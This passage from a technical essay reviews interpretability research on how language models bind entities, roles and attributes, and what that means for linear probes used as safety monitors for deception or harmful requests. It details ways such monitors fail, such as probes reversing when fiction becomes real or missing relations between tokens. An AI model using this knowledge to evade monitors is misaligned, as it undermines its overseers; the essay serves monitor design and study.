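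A network could also use pointers, adding to one token a transformed code for the *position* of another, giving tᵢ + A_r·pⱼ, where pⱼ encodes position j. A probe might easily read that position, but knowing a deceiver's position helps a monitor only if the monitor then looks up which entity is there.

### The "dark matter" argument

Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that a network represents but that dictionary learning and probes fail to find. They give two reasons to expect it.

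If a network binds vectors by a compressed outer product, m features can generate m² product features, most of them rare. In the authors' example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each occurs in one text out of 1,000, independently of the others. Then there are a million possible products, and each occurs in about one text out of a million. A dictionary-learning method would need an enormous dataset for each product to appear even a few times.

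The other source is identifiers, which may be effectively random from one text to the next, except that matching ones are close together and different ones are far apart. A dictionary of fixed directions has nothing stable to learn from them.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as "conjectural" and note that many involve idealised settings. Rarity mainly affects methods that learn from existing text, and an operator who already knows which compound to look for can write a thousand examples of it. The paper also raises the possibility that, if the network forms its products by a rule, researchers may be able to factor the ones they find and predict the rest. Identifiers are a more serious obstacle for monitors than rarity, because examples don't help a linear probe whose target has no fixed direction. A monitor that compares tokens could still find the link.

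Each encoding fails on different inputs, which gives experiments a way to tell them apart.

| Encoding | Monitor that suffices | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of parts | For one item with on/off strengths, a linear threshold; for graded strengths, a separate threshold for each part | A strong single part fools the linear threshold; no monitor can recover swapped pairings |
| Separate direction for each compound | One linear probe for each compound | New compounds, unless a known rule generates their directions |
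| Matrix binding | A linear probe along A·v_i for each entity and role | A probe for one role or token position misses the echo in another; events that share a vector lose their pairings |
| Tensor product | A linear probe along f_i⊗r_j, or f_i⊗u_j if roles overlap | A probe from one contrasting pair falls to chance on unrelated pairs; events that share a vector lose their pairings |
| Circular convolution | A linear probe along r_j⊛f_i, or unbinding followed by a comparison with known candidates | Noise grows as √(k/n); similar entities and nested clauses defeat a fixed threshold |
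| Shared identifiers | A comparison between the identifiers of two tokens | Linear probes fail when identifiers vary between texts; pooling destroys the match |

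## Decoding experiments on combinations of two properties

Unlike a holistic code, a compositional code represents "harmful" with the same direction in fiction as in real requests. To find out which code a network uses, researchers vary two properties independently and check what a linear probe can read. Neuroscientists, who call such a probe a decoder, rely on two measurements.

Cross-condition transfer tests whether a decoder for property A, trained on cases where property B has one value, works on cases where B has another. The decoder should succeed if the code is compositional. The other measurement splits the conditions into two equal groups in every possible way and counts the splits for which a linear decoder can tell the two groups apart. A holistic code should score highest on this measurement, because a linear decoder can separate any set of conditions from the rest.

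### A four-condition example

Let A again be "harmful" and B "real". Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests, the second is 1 for real ones, and the third is d when exactly one of the two properties is present, so d is the strength of an exclusive-or direction.

| Request | Activation |
|---|---|
| Harmless, fictional | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful, fictional | (1, 0, d) |
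| Harmless, real | (0, 1, d) |
| Harmful, real | (1, 1, 0) |

Four conditions can be split into two pairs in three ways: by harm, by reality, or by the exclusive-or of the two. When d = 0, the points are the corners of a square, and a linear decoder can separate the pairs by harm or by reality but not by exclusive-or. Any larger d lifts two opposite corners off the plane, so a linear decoder can separate the pairs in all three ways.

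To measure transfer, we train a decoder for harm on fiction alone. Its direction is the difference between the two fictional activations, (1, 0, d). Harmless fiction scores 0 and harmful fiction scores 1 + d², and we put the threshold halfway between them. The harmless real request scores d² and the harmful one scores 1, a gap of 1 − d².

| d | Gap in fiction | Gap in real requests | Result on real requests |
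|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Correct, with a smaller margin |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Chance |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | Reversed |

At d = 0 the code is purely compositional. At d = 1 it is holistic, because the four points are equally far apart, as they would be if each condition had its own perpendicular direction. At d = 0.5 the network has some of the advantages of both codes, since all three groupings are separable and the decoder for harm still transfers.

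A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the direction of harm in fiction, (1, 0, d), with its direction in real requests, (1, 0, −d). The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − d²)/(1 + d²), which is 1 for the square (d = 0), 0.6 at d = 0.5 and 0 at d = 1.

### Neurons with mixed selectivity

Real neurons seldom respond to only one task variable. Rigotti and colleagues drew attention to this property, called mixed selectivity, in 2013. If a neuron's response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts, it adds something like the third coordinate above, and a linear decoder can separate more groupings.

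In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) asked whether such neurons can also support transfer. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without a signal.

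After the monkeys had seen one or more images under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules. They seem to have tracked which set of rules was in force, a hidden variable that Bernardi and colleagues call the context.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Just before an image appeared, decoders could separate most of these groupings in all three areas, with a mean accuracy between 0.70 and 0.75. Far fewer groupings passed the transfer test. Context and reward passed it in all three areas. The monkey's last action passed it in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could detect it there.

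After the image appeared, the mean accuracy rose to about 0.88. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder decoded the context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but transfer was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, accuracy was also about 0.9, but the transfer score was about 0.8. A developer who tested a probe only on new examples from its training conditions could not distinguish these two codes.

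The recordings also resemble the middle case in the example, where d = 0.5. Bernardi and colleagues simulated a purely compositional code by placing the eight conditions at the corners of a box, with sides chosen to match the transfer scores in the data. They ran 100 simulations for each area, and decoders separated the groupings less well in every simulation than in the real recordings.

When the monkeys made errors, the transfer score for context was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each frontal area. The paper reports no significant fall in ordinary decoding, but its estimates for that also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07, and were far noisier. The data therefore don't establish that the context remained just as readable during errors.

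Bernardi and colleagues got a cleaner result from an artificial network that they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Decoders reading the network's last hidden layer could separate all 35 groupings of the digits, with a mean accuracy of 0.96, but only the two groupings that the network had learned to report passed the transfer test.

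Transfer can also appear gradually with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, cells that distinguished two contexts for one pair of colours did not at first do so for another pair. After the animals were trained, a context decoder fitted to only one pair also worked on the other.

### The same task in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the monkeys' task into text. A model saw a nonsense word such as "baf" or "teq", answered "left" or "right", and read how much money it had won. The correct answers for all four words reversed at unannounced moments. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the word immediately after its first error following a reversal.

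In Llama and Qwen models, a decoder could tell which word the model was looking at with an accuracy of 0.99 whether or not the session showed inference. The context differed:

| Measure for context | Sessions with inference | Sessions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| Transfer to other words | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| Parallelism score | 0.495 | 0.407 |

In both groups, transfer is almost as good as ordinary decoding, unlike with the prefrontal code that could be decoded but did not transfer at all. Inference was associated with context being easier to decode and encoded somewhat more consistently across words. The difference was mostly in the higher layers, so how well a monitor transfers may depend on which layer it reads.

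### Exclusive-ors of arbitrary features

Sam Marks had heard the claim that when two features are linearly readable in a language model, their exclusive-or often is too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. He thought this absurd and ran experiments to disprove it. He reported the result in January 2024, and Newgas (2025) later tried to explain it in *Compressed Computation*.

The data were 1,500 statements that place a city in a country and 1,500 negated ones, about half of them true. Marks put "Alice:" before half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes took as input the layer 14 activation of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop.

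The exclusive-or of "true" and "contains *not*" indicates whether the city really is in the country, regardless of the negation, while the exclusive-or of "begins with *Alice*" and "contains *not*" has no obvious meaning. Probes decoded both with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as they did every other exclusive-or that Marks tried. A linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or from a plain sum of the representations of the two properties, so the model's activations had to contain something beyond that sum.

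A reader who tried Amazon reviews on another model got a different result. They could decode the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy each, but the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75%. That is a weak result, because "at least one of the two" agrees with exclusive-or in three of the four combinations.

#### Useful computation or by-product

One proposed explanation is that exclusive-ors are useful. If a, b and their exclusive-or x each have a direction, then every yes-or-no function of a and b is linearly readable. For example, "a and b" equals (a + b − x)/2. A model might compute many combinations early on, before it is settled which ones are needed, so that later layers can use the relevant ones.

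A model can't make every combination of many features linearly separable. A theorem by Forster implies that doing so for the exclusive-or of every subset of n features takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which would be enough for at most 24 features. The main experiments tested only exclusive-ors of pairs, which this limit doesn't rule out.

Exclusive-ors could instead be a by-product. Suppose the model computes "harmful" slightly differently in fiction than in real requests, perhaps because some attention heads carry both properties and the two interfere. The direction of harm then tilts one way in real requests and the other way in fiction, which is the effect of the third coordinate in the four-condition example. A probe can detect even a small tilt if it is consistent.

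Marks tested a simpler version of this idea, that exclusive-ors appear by chance in any large network. He shuffled the model's weights, repeated the experiment, and concluded that chance was not the explanation. Critics replied that a shuffled network is a poor comparison because it lacks the general-purpose features that might produce exclusive-ors as a side effect. Some probes on the shuffled network had also scored well below 50%. Marks attributed these scores to dependence between the training and test statements, then repeated the test with 10,000 generated texts to check that explanation.

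Newgas's toy network supports the by-product explanation. It had 1,000 neurons and 100 on/off inputs, three of them active at a time, and was trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Each connection from an input to a neuron ended up with one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups that respond differently to the four combinations of input values. A weighted sum of the groups can give AND, and different weights give exclusive-or or any other function of the two inputs, even though the network was trained only on AND.

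In Newgas's example, the weights that read an exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as large overall as those that read a single input. Standard training penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the single input. This tendency can reverse under a different penalty. The network is also far simpler than a language model.

### When a probe reverses

A monitor can fail because its probe learned an exclusive-or by accident. If every training example is fictional, "harmful" and "exactly one of harmful and real" apply to the same examples, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe learns. In real requests, the two are opposites. Marks argued that if both directions were equally strong, a probe would learn their sum and its accuracy would fall to chance once B changed, which is the d = 1 case above.

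One objection was that this is an ordinary spurious correlation, in which a probe learns something that happens to correlate with its target. Marks agreed that it was a spurious correlation but thought it was harder to fix than usual, because nobody can balance a dataset against every function of every irrelevant feature.

Probes in practice often transfer reasonably well, so the argument must overstate the problem. The usual explanation is that basic directions are stronger than exclusive-or directions, and Marks's data partly support this. When directions were ranked by how much the activations varied along them, "contains *not*" lay along the first and "begins with *Alice*" along the third, but their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained only on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

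Transfer from plain statements to negated ones was worse, and later studies help explain why. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a way to measure the problem by finding the direction from false to true separately for plain and negated statements. The sum of the two directions is a general truth direction, and their difference reverses under negation. These would be the first and third coordinates in the four-condition example.

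Using a similar division, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the reversing direction dominates early in the network and the general direction dominates by the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with about 0.1 for the general direction. In the example, a similar ratio would make d² almost 4, enough to reverse the probe completely. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also found separate directions in Llama-2 for truth, for negation and for the truth of the statement without its negation. The last is the exclusive-or of the other two, and is plainly a meaningful feature here.

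The reply therefore works for an arbitrary property such as a speaker's name, at least in the middle layers, but not for a property that changes the meaning of A. For monitors, negation, quotation and fiction are likely to change the meaning of A.

Even a weak exclusive-or can make an alarm unreliable. With d = 0.5 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 added to each coordinate, the probe with its threshold set on fiction makes errors on about 1% of fictional requests and about 9% of real ones. Its AUROC on the real requests is still 0.97, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would see little wrong.

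Weak effects can also add up. If k unrelated properties stay constant in training and all change in use, the gap between harmful and harmless inputs falls from 1 + kd² to 1 − kd². With d = 0.1, changing one property hardly matters, but changing a hundred would reduce the probe to chance. This calculation assumes perpendicular directions of equal strength, which real networks won't have, but moving from short test prompts to long agent transcripts does change many properties at once.

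The remedy is to vary B in the training data. If half the harmful examples and half the harmless ones are fictional, the exclusive-or cancels out of the difference between the averages and leaves the direction (1, 0, 0). Each property only has to vary independently of harm, so a developer doesn't need every combination of properties. This is feasible for language, format and fiction, but it doesn't help with a property that nobody thought to vary. It therefore makes sense to also keep whole conditions out of training and test on them, as the neuroscientists do.

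### What the network uses

These decoding results don't show whether a network uses what a probe can read. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that more complex probes risk finding features the network doesn't use, but Bernardi and colleagues' digit network shows that simple linear probes can find them too. The network had learned to report two groupings, yet a linear decoder could read all 35 groupings. Transfer distinguished the two it had learned in that case, so it is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it still measures the activations and not their effects.

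To test for a causal effect, Zeng and Wang trained models to make the directions for each task variable more parallel, without training them on the task's text. The share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. The gain was largest when they applied the training to the higher layers, and small and not statistically significant when they applied it only to the lower ones. This suggests that more parallel directions help, but changing the models' weights may have had other effects that contributed to the gain.

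*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) intervened on the activations of two language models as they judged whether one sentence followed from another, when either might contain a negation. The answer depends on whether the sentences describe the same event and on whether exactly one of them is negated, which is an exclusive-or. The study searched for a small set of directions for each fact, then replaced the activation along those directions with values from a different example. Changing both sets together produced the predicted answer more reliably than changing either alone.

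These models thus appear to use an exclusive-or. But the exclusive-or directions did not reliably have the same effect when the sentences described the same event as when they described different events, so a monitor's reading along them may not mean the same thing in every context.

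## Intervention experiments on how language models tie attributes to entities

To test a hypothesis about how a language model records which attribute belongs to which entity, researchers change the model's activations and check whether its answers change as expected. For example, one text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, while another says that Carol lives in the capital of Peru and Dave lives in the capital of Norway. An experimenter runs the model on both texts, replaces the activations at "France" with those at "Peru", and asks the model which city Alice lives in.

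If the activation at "France" were a holistic code for "Alice in France", the activation copied from "Peru" would mean "Carol in Peru", and the model would have no city for Alice. If the activation contained the country and a tag for "first pair", the model should answer "Lima", because Peru belonged to the first pair in the text it was copied from.

### Binding identifiers

This line of work began with *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that a model attaches the same abstract tag, a binding identifier, to a person's name and to that person's country. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model retrieves the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

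Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and 100 texts like the one about Alice and Bob. The researchers replaced a word's activations in every layer and kept the other words' activations fixed. When they copied in the activations for a new first country, the model placed Alice in that country's capital and still placed Bob in Bangkok. When they copied in those for a new first name, the model placed the new person in Paris. When they copied in both, the model paired the new name with the new country and had no clear preference when asked about Alice.

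Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the identifier was simply a word's position in the text. They altered the position signals that attention uses so that the two names seemed to trade places, and the answers hardly changed. Altering the countries' position signals made the model somewhat more likely to choose whichever country seemed to come later, no matter whom the question was about.

They then tried to move the identifiers alone. If a model simply adds them, then for pair k

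activation at the name = (vector for the name) + bₖ
activation at the country = (vector for the country) + cₖ

The particular countries average out over many texts, so subtracting the first country's average activation from the second's leaves c₂ − c₁. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the one at "Thailand". Alice and Thailand should then share an identifier. They did the same with the names. The accuracies below count answers that agree with the original text, after correcting for the model's general preference for some answers.

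| Activations shifted | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Shifting one side changed almost every pairing of name and country, and shifting both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. So the model's answer depends on whether two identifiers match, not on which identifiers they are. A linear probe can't detect such a match, even when given both words together, as the algebra of shared identifiers showed.

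Identifiers also seem to form a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs in LLaMA-13b and added new vectors made by combining identifier differences in various proportions. Accuracy was near 50%, which is chance, when the two new identifiers were close together, and high when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the original identifiers. A monitor that compares identifiers would presumably also have trouble distinguishing pairs whose identifiers are close.

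The vectors carried over between tasks to varying degrees. In texts with three pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.33, vectors estimated on the capitals task itself gave 0.88. Vectors from sentences that listed all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, those from a task about foods gave 0.80, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

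These results favour a compositional code. The model uses the same vector for a country no matter who lives there, and the same identifiers for any names and countries. Dictionary learning could not find a direction for "Alice in France" because there isn't one.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task that listed the options first, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then copied in activations from a text with the letters swapped, taken from the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it. This was almost enough to make the model use the swapped letters. It would have changed nothing if the model had used identifiers, because "Negative" was the first option in both texts. The copied activations apparently contained the letter itself. This is closer to a holistic code, although the experiment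 doesn't show whether the model combines letters and options by a general rule. A probe at that word might well detect the pairing.

### Order of mention

In Feng and Steinhardt's texts, the first name always went with the first country, so a binding identifier could be a number that counts pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a number in texts that put seven items in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and searched for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations' position along one of these directions followed the order in which the text mentioned the boxes.

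Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone" and then to "map". Sometimes two different steps gave the same object, or one step skipped an object. According to Dai and colleagues, this happens because each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step can stop short of the next range or jump over it. Adding filler words at the start of the text, which changes every word's position but not the order of the boxes, had almost no effect on the reading along this direction.

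Feng and Steinhardt's position test is compatible with this result. After the model had computed the words' activations, the test changed the words' apparent positions, so any record of order inside those activations remained.

When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention an apple and a box without putting one in the other, the ordering signal was only slightly weaker. This result is more troubling for a monitor, because the same index on "contractor" and "deceived" might mean only that each came second in its list. A monitor would need separate evidence that the text relates the two.

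*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a model's activations reflect the order of names or the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each of three models, the activation at the end of a question about such texts was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

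Zhou then measured how this activation changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second, and averaged the change over many texts. Adding this average change once, while the model was answering a question about a new list of four facts, made the model give the content of the new list's second fact. Across all switches between the four facts, the intervention selected the intended fact in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of equal length almost never selected it. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the rates fell to 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%. Order therefore explains well how Qwen answers questions about simple lists, but only partly explains how Llama does.

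In one of Zhou's tests, which used facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the activation depended on which fact the question was about and which role it asked for, the one who loves or the one who is loved. These two variables explained 65% to 82% of the variation between questions in new texts, which suggests that the models use the same code for a role regardless of who fills it.

### When order is not enough

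Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order becomes unreliable in the middle of a list. A text with two pairs contains only the easy cases, the first and the last. The paper proposes that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer, and it uses pairs of texts designed so that each way leads to a different answer.

In one example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. Its question is about Ann. The experimenter copies the activation at the last token of the second text into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer.

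| Retrieval | What the copied activation contains | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the clause, which is second | Jam |
| Lexical | The name in the question, Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |

In Gemma-2-2b with 20 groups, the answer followed the copied position when it was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, only about 20% of answers followed position, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper there.

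The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention in these models only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain any information about tea, so the model copies a pointer to Tim onto "tea". When the question "Who loves tea?" mentions tea, the model picks up the pointer and follows it back to Tim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this was a pointer and not the answer itself by making it point to a word that was missing from the original text. The model didn't produce that word, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later, after retrieval.

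They also fitted a formula that adds the three signals, with position as a broad bump and the other two as sharp spikes. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every group the same probability. The pattern of mechanisms was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

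Zhou offers a geometric reason why it is harder to intervene on facts in the middle of a list. The codes for successive facts get closer together as the list goes on, and the intervention worked more reliably on a fact whose code was far from its neighbours. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar difficulty with a linear probe, which could easily separate the first and last groups by their activations, but the middle groups overlapped, especially in longer lists. A monitor that relied on order to identify which of 20 people had planned a fraud would be most likely to accuse someone mentioned just before or after the culprit.

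The lexical signal gives monitors a better chance because it concerns the name itself rather than a temporary number. If the activation at "deceived" contains a copy of "the contractor", a linear probe could in principle learn that combination, as with matrix binding. But the signal exists only for names that came earlier, and it weakened when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal also nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

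None of the three mechanisms needs a separate code for every pair, so they all support composition. But they conflict with the original account of what the activation at an attribute contains. Feng and Steinhardt thought that only the attribute and its identifier affected the answer, but lexical retrieval also requires a trace of the name. Their texts had only two pairs, which would have made this trace hard to notice, because position works well for the first and last pairs.

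### Stories about what people believe

The states that a safety monitor has to track are more like a character's beliefs than like boxes and drinks. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink and may or may not see what the other does. They analysed Llama-3-70B in most detail and repeated the work on two other models.

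Suppose a model reads that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and it is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gives each person, container and drink a code for its order, first or second. By layers 33 to 38, the activation at each drink contains the order codes of the person and container that go with it. The model gets matching codes for Carla and the cup from the question, compares them with the codes stored at the drinks, and retrieves the order code of the right drink, "second". In a separate step, between layers 52 and 56, it uses that code to retrieve the word "coffee". The paper calls each of these retrievals a lookback.

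An intervention shows the two steps. In another story, Carla acts first and pours tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of that story into the original. When they copied it at layers after 56, the answer became "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activation meant "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. A probe at that token and depth could learn to detect "first", but it would need information from the rest of the story to determine what "first" referred to.

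Other stories contained a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which determines whether Bob knows about Carla's drink. The researchers took a story in which he can't see her and tried to make the model answer as if he could. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both did. This would be expected if the model ties the sentence to the question by matching codes, since changing only one of the codes produces a mismatch.

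A probe might still detect "can observe" from the visibility sentence, which states it explicitly. Determining whose knowledge the sentence changes is harder, and a monitor may have to compare tokens as the model does. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what the model retrieves in this last step, because stories with only two characters leave several possibilities open.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) directly examined the query and key vectors that attention compares to select which earlier token to read. The vectors clustered by both order and word identity, and the query clusters aligned with the key clusters. This supports the view that models retrieve bound information by matching.

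### Spliced activations

In all these experiments, the model could still be storing a relation as a label on one of the entities. For example, it might record "Alice has daughter Beth" by adding "has mother Alice" to the activation at "Beth". Alternatively, it might represent a family with three unnamed places and attach a name to each.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested these hypotheses against each other. One text says that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. Another says the same of Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" and asked the model about the resulting family. If the activations at "Eve" contained the label "has mother Daisy", the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. If they contained only a name and a place in the structure, Eve should take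 Beth's place, and the model should answer that her mother is Alice.

The models answered Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second sentence still mentioned only Beth. Qin and colleagues found similar results in 14 settings, including age comparisons and biological interactions, and in all of their 11 models that could do the underlying task. The larger models also performed well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, which would be surprising if they relied on a learned code for each combination.

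Names and places appear to combine by addition. Qin and colleagues put the same name in two different places, subtracted one activation from the other, and used the difference to swap the places of two people in a new text. This worked in most settings and models. The method closely resembles Feng and Steinhardt's mean shifts, except that the vector moves a person within a network of relations instead of changing how the items in two lists are paired.

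The result is strong evidence for a compositional code, but it fits the ordering account less well. Qin and colleagues ruled out a simple sequence of word positions, but a code for "second person" would predict the same answers, because Beth and Eve are each the second person their text introduces. Zhou's codes, however, count facts, and Beth takes part in two. The two studies may be describing different stages, since Zhou looked at the end of the question and Qin and colleagues looked at names in the text. The result is also in tension with lexical retrieval, which needs a trace of one name at another word, much like the label the splicing experiment failed to find. Such traces might appear with longer lists, but the splicing experiment used only three people.

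Qin and colleagues also copied the activations for Carol between two texts that differed only in their first relation. Beth was Alice's daughter in one text and her mother in the other. The model's answers about Alice and Carol mostly followed the original first relation, so it must have combined the two relations when it answered the question, though there were exceptions, especially in family trees. A monitor that scans a transcript may therefore find no trace of a relation that is only implied by two others, because the model may not have computed it yet.

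The other experiment edited some of the entries that attention retrieves for Alice, using values from Daisy. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. The two directions of one relation therefore rely on partly separate entries. A monitor that passes a test of finding the victim of a known deceiver may still fail to find the deceiver of a known victim.

### Reading a relation at one token

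A probe that reads a single position can miss a relation that the model represents as a match between tokens, but sometimes one token contains enough information to be useful. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give each person several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In the activation at an attribute word, such as "Berlin", they found a grid with one axis for the person's index and another for the relation's index. When they moved the activation of "Berlin" around this grid, the model's answers changed to match its new position.

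They also tested the grid as a monitor, on a task from earlier work on propositional probes, which try to recover whole statements from activations. A typical text says that the nurse lives in Singapore, the CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The method identified the right person from the activation at "female" with 0.95 accuracy when the text agreed with stereotypes and 0.94 when it contradicted them.

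However, the method identifies someone as "person 2", not as "the CEO". A monitor built this way needs a separate step to establish who person 2 is, for instance by reading the number at each name. It also needs suitable calibration data, because a grid fitted to texts about one subject worked unevenly on others until the researchers corrected for the shift between them. An operator who fits the method to short examples about places and jobs can't assume that it will work on an agent's transcripts.

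Almost all the texts in these experiments are short or artificial, and most attributes are single words. When Feng and Steinhardt used one-sentence biographies instead, replacing the first token of a biography did not transfer the person's occupation, because the information was spread over many tokens. A description of a plan or a motive would usually be at least as long as one of these biographies.

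Intentions raise a further problem because a model that plans to deceive its user may never have read or written a sentence stating that plan, whereas these texts include explicit statements that Alice lives in France or that Bob can see Carla. There may also be no word that refers to the deceiver, in which case a monitor might have no identifier to compare. Even in the belief experiments, every belief follows from explicit statements about who did what and who could see it. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only 80 examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, so their results don't show what the activations look like when a model mixes up two people's beliefs.

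## Studies that fit a role and filler structure to network activations

These studies try to write a formula for a network's whole activation. They assume that the network encodes a sentence as a tensor product representation, which multiplies each word's vector by the vector for its role, using the tensor product, and adds the results. They search for the word and role vectors that best reproduce the network's activations. If this works, an operator might be able to calculate a probe for "the model as deceiver" from one vector for the model and another for the role, without any examples of models deceiving people.

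### Replacing an activation with a formula

The method was introduced in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), which applied it to recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and can compress it into a single vector. Researchers first train such a network and freeze it. They then tell a much simpler model which filler occupies which role in each input. The simple model learns a vector for every filler and every role, along with a linear map W and a constant b, so that

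W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

comes as close as possible to the frozen network's activation. Finally, the researchers give the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of the real activation and check whether the network still produces the right answer.

This test can fail. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists of letters and tried several definitions of a role. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, every copy gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time. The fit was poor when they counted only from the left, and when they gave all letters the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum.

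The 2018 work found that a role and filler structure closely fit the activations of recurrent networks trained on artificial sequences, but warned that the usual ways of training sentence representations might not produce robust structure. Zhang and McCoy have since applied the method to current language models.

### Fits to number sequences and sentences

Zhang and McCoy first trained six small recurrent networks of three designs (a plain RNN, an LSTM and a GRU) to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When the formula's output replaced the real activation, the networks got the whole sequence right 99.97% of the time on average. R², the share of the variation in the activations that the formula reproduces, averaged 0.9385. The plain RNN that reversed sequences had an R² of only 0.83 but made no errors, so the rest of the variation was evidently unnecessary for this task.

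For natural language, they used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to sentence vectors from three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, and R² was between 0.90 and 0.94. They also fitted it to the last layer's activation at the full stop in three language models, and R² was 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. What the formula misses may be irrelevant, but it could include links between a particular subject and a particular object, which a sum over separate roles can't express.

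A fitted formula also provides probes without further training. Zhang and McCoy built these probes by approximately reversing W and unbinding each role. Guessing among 77 occupations would be right about 1% of the time.

| Model | Role | Trained probe | Probe built from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
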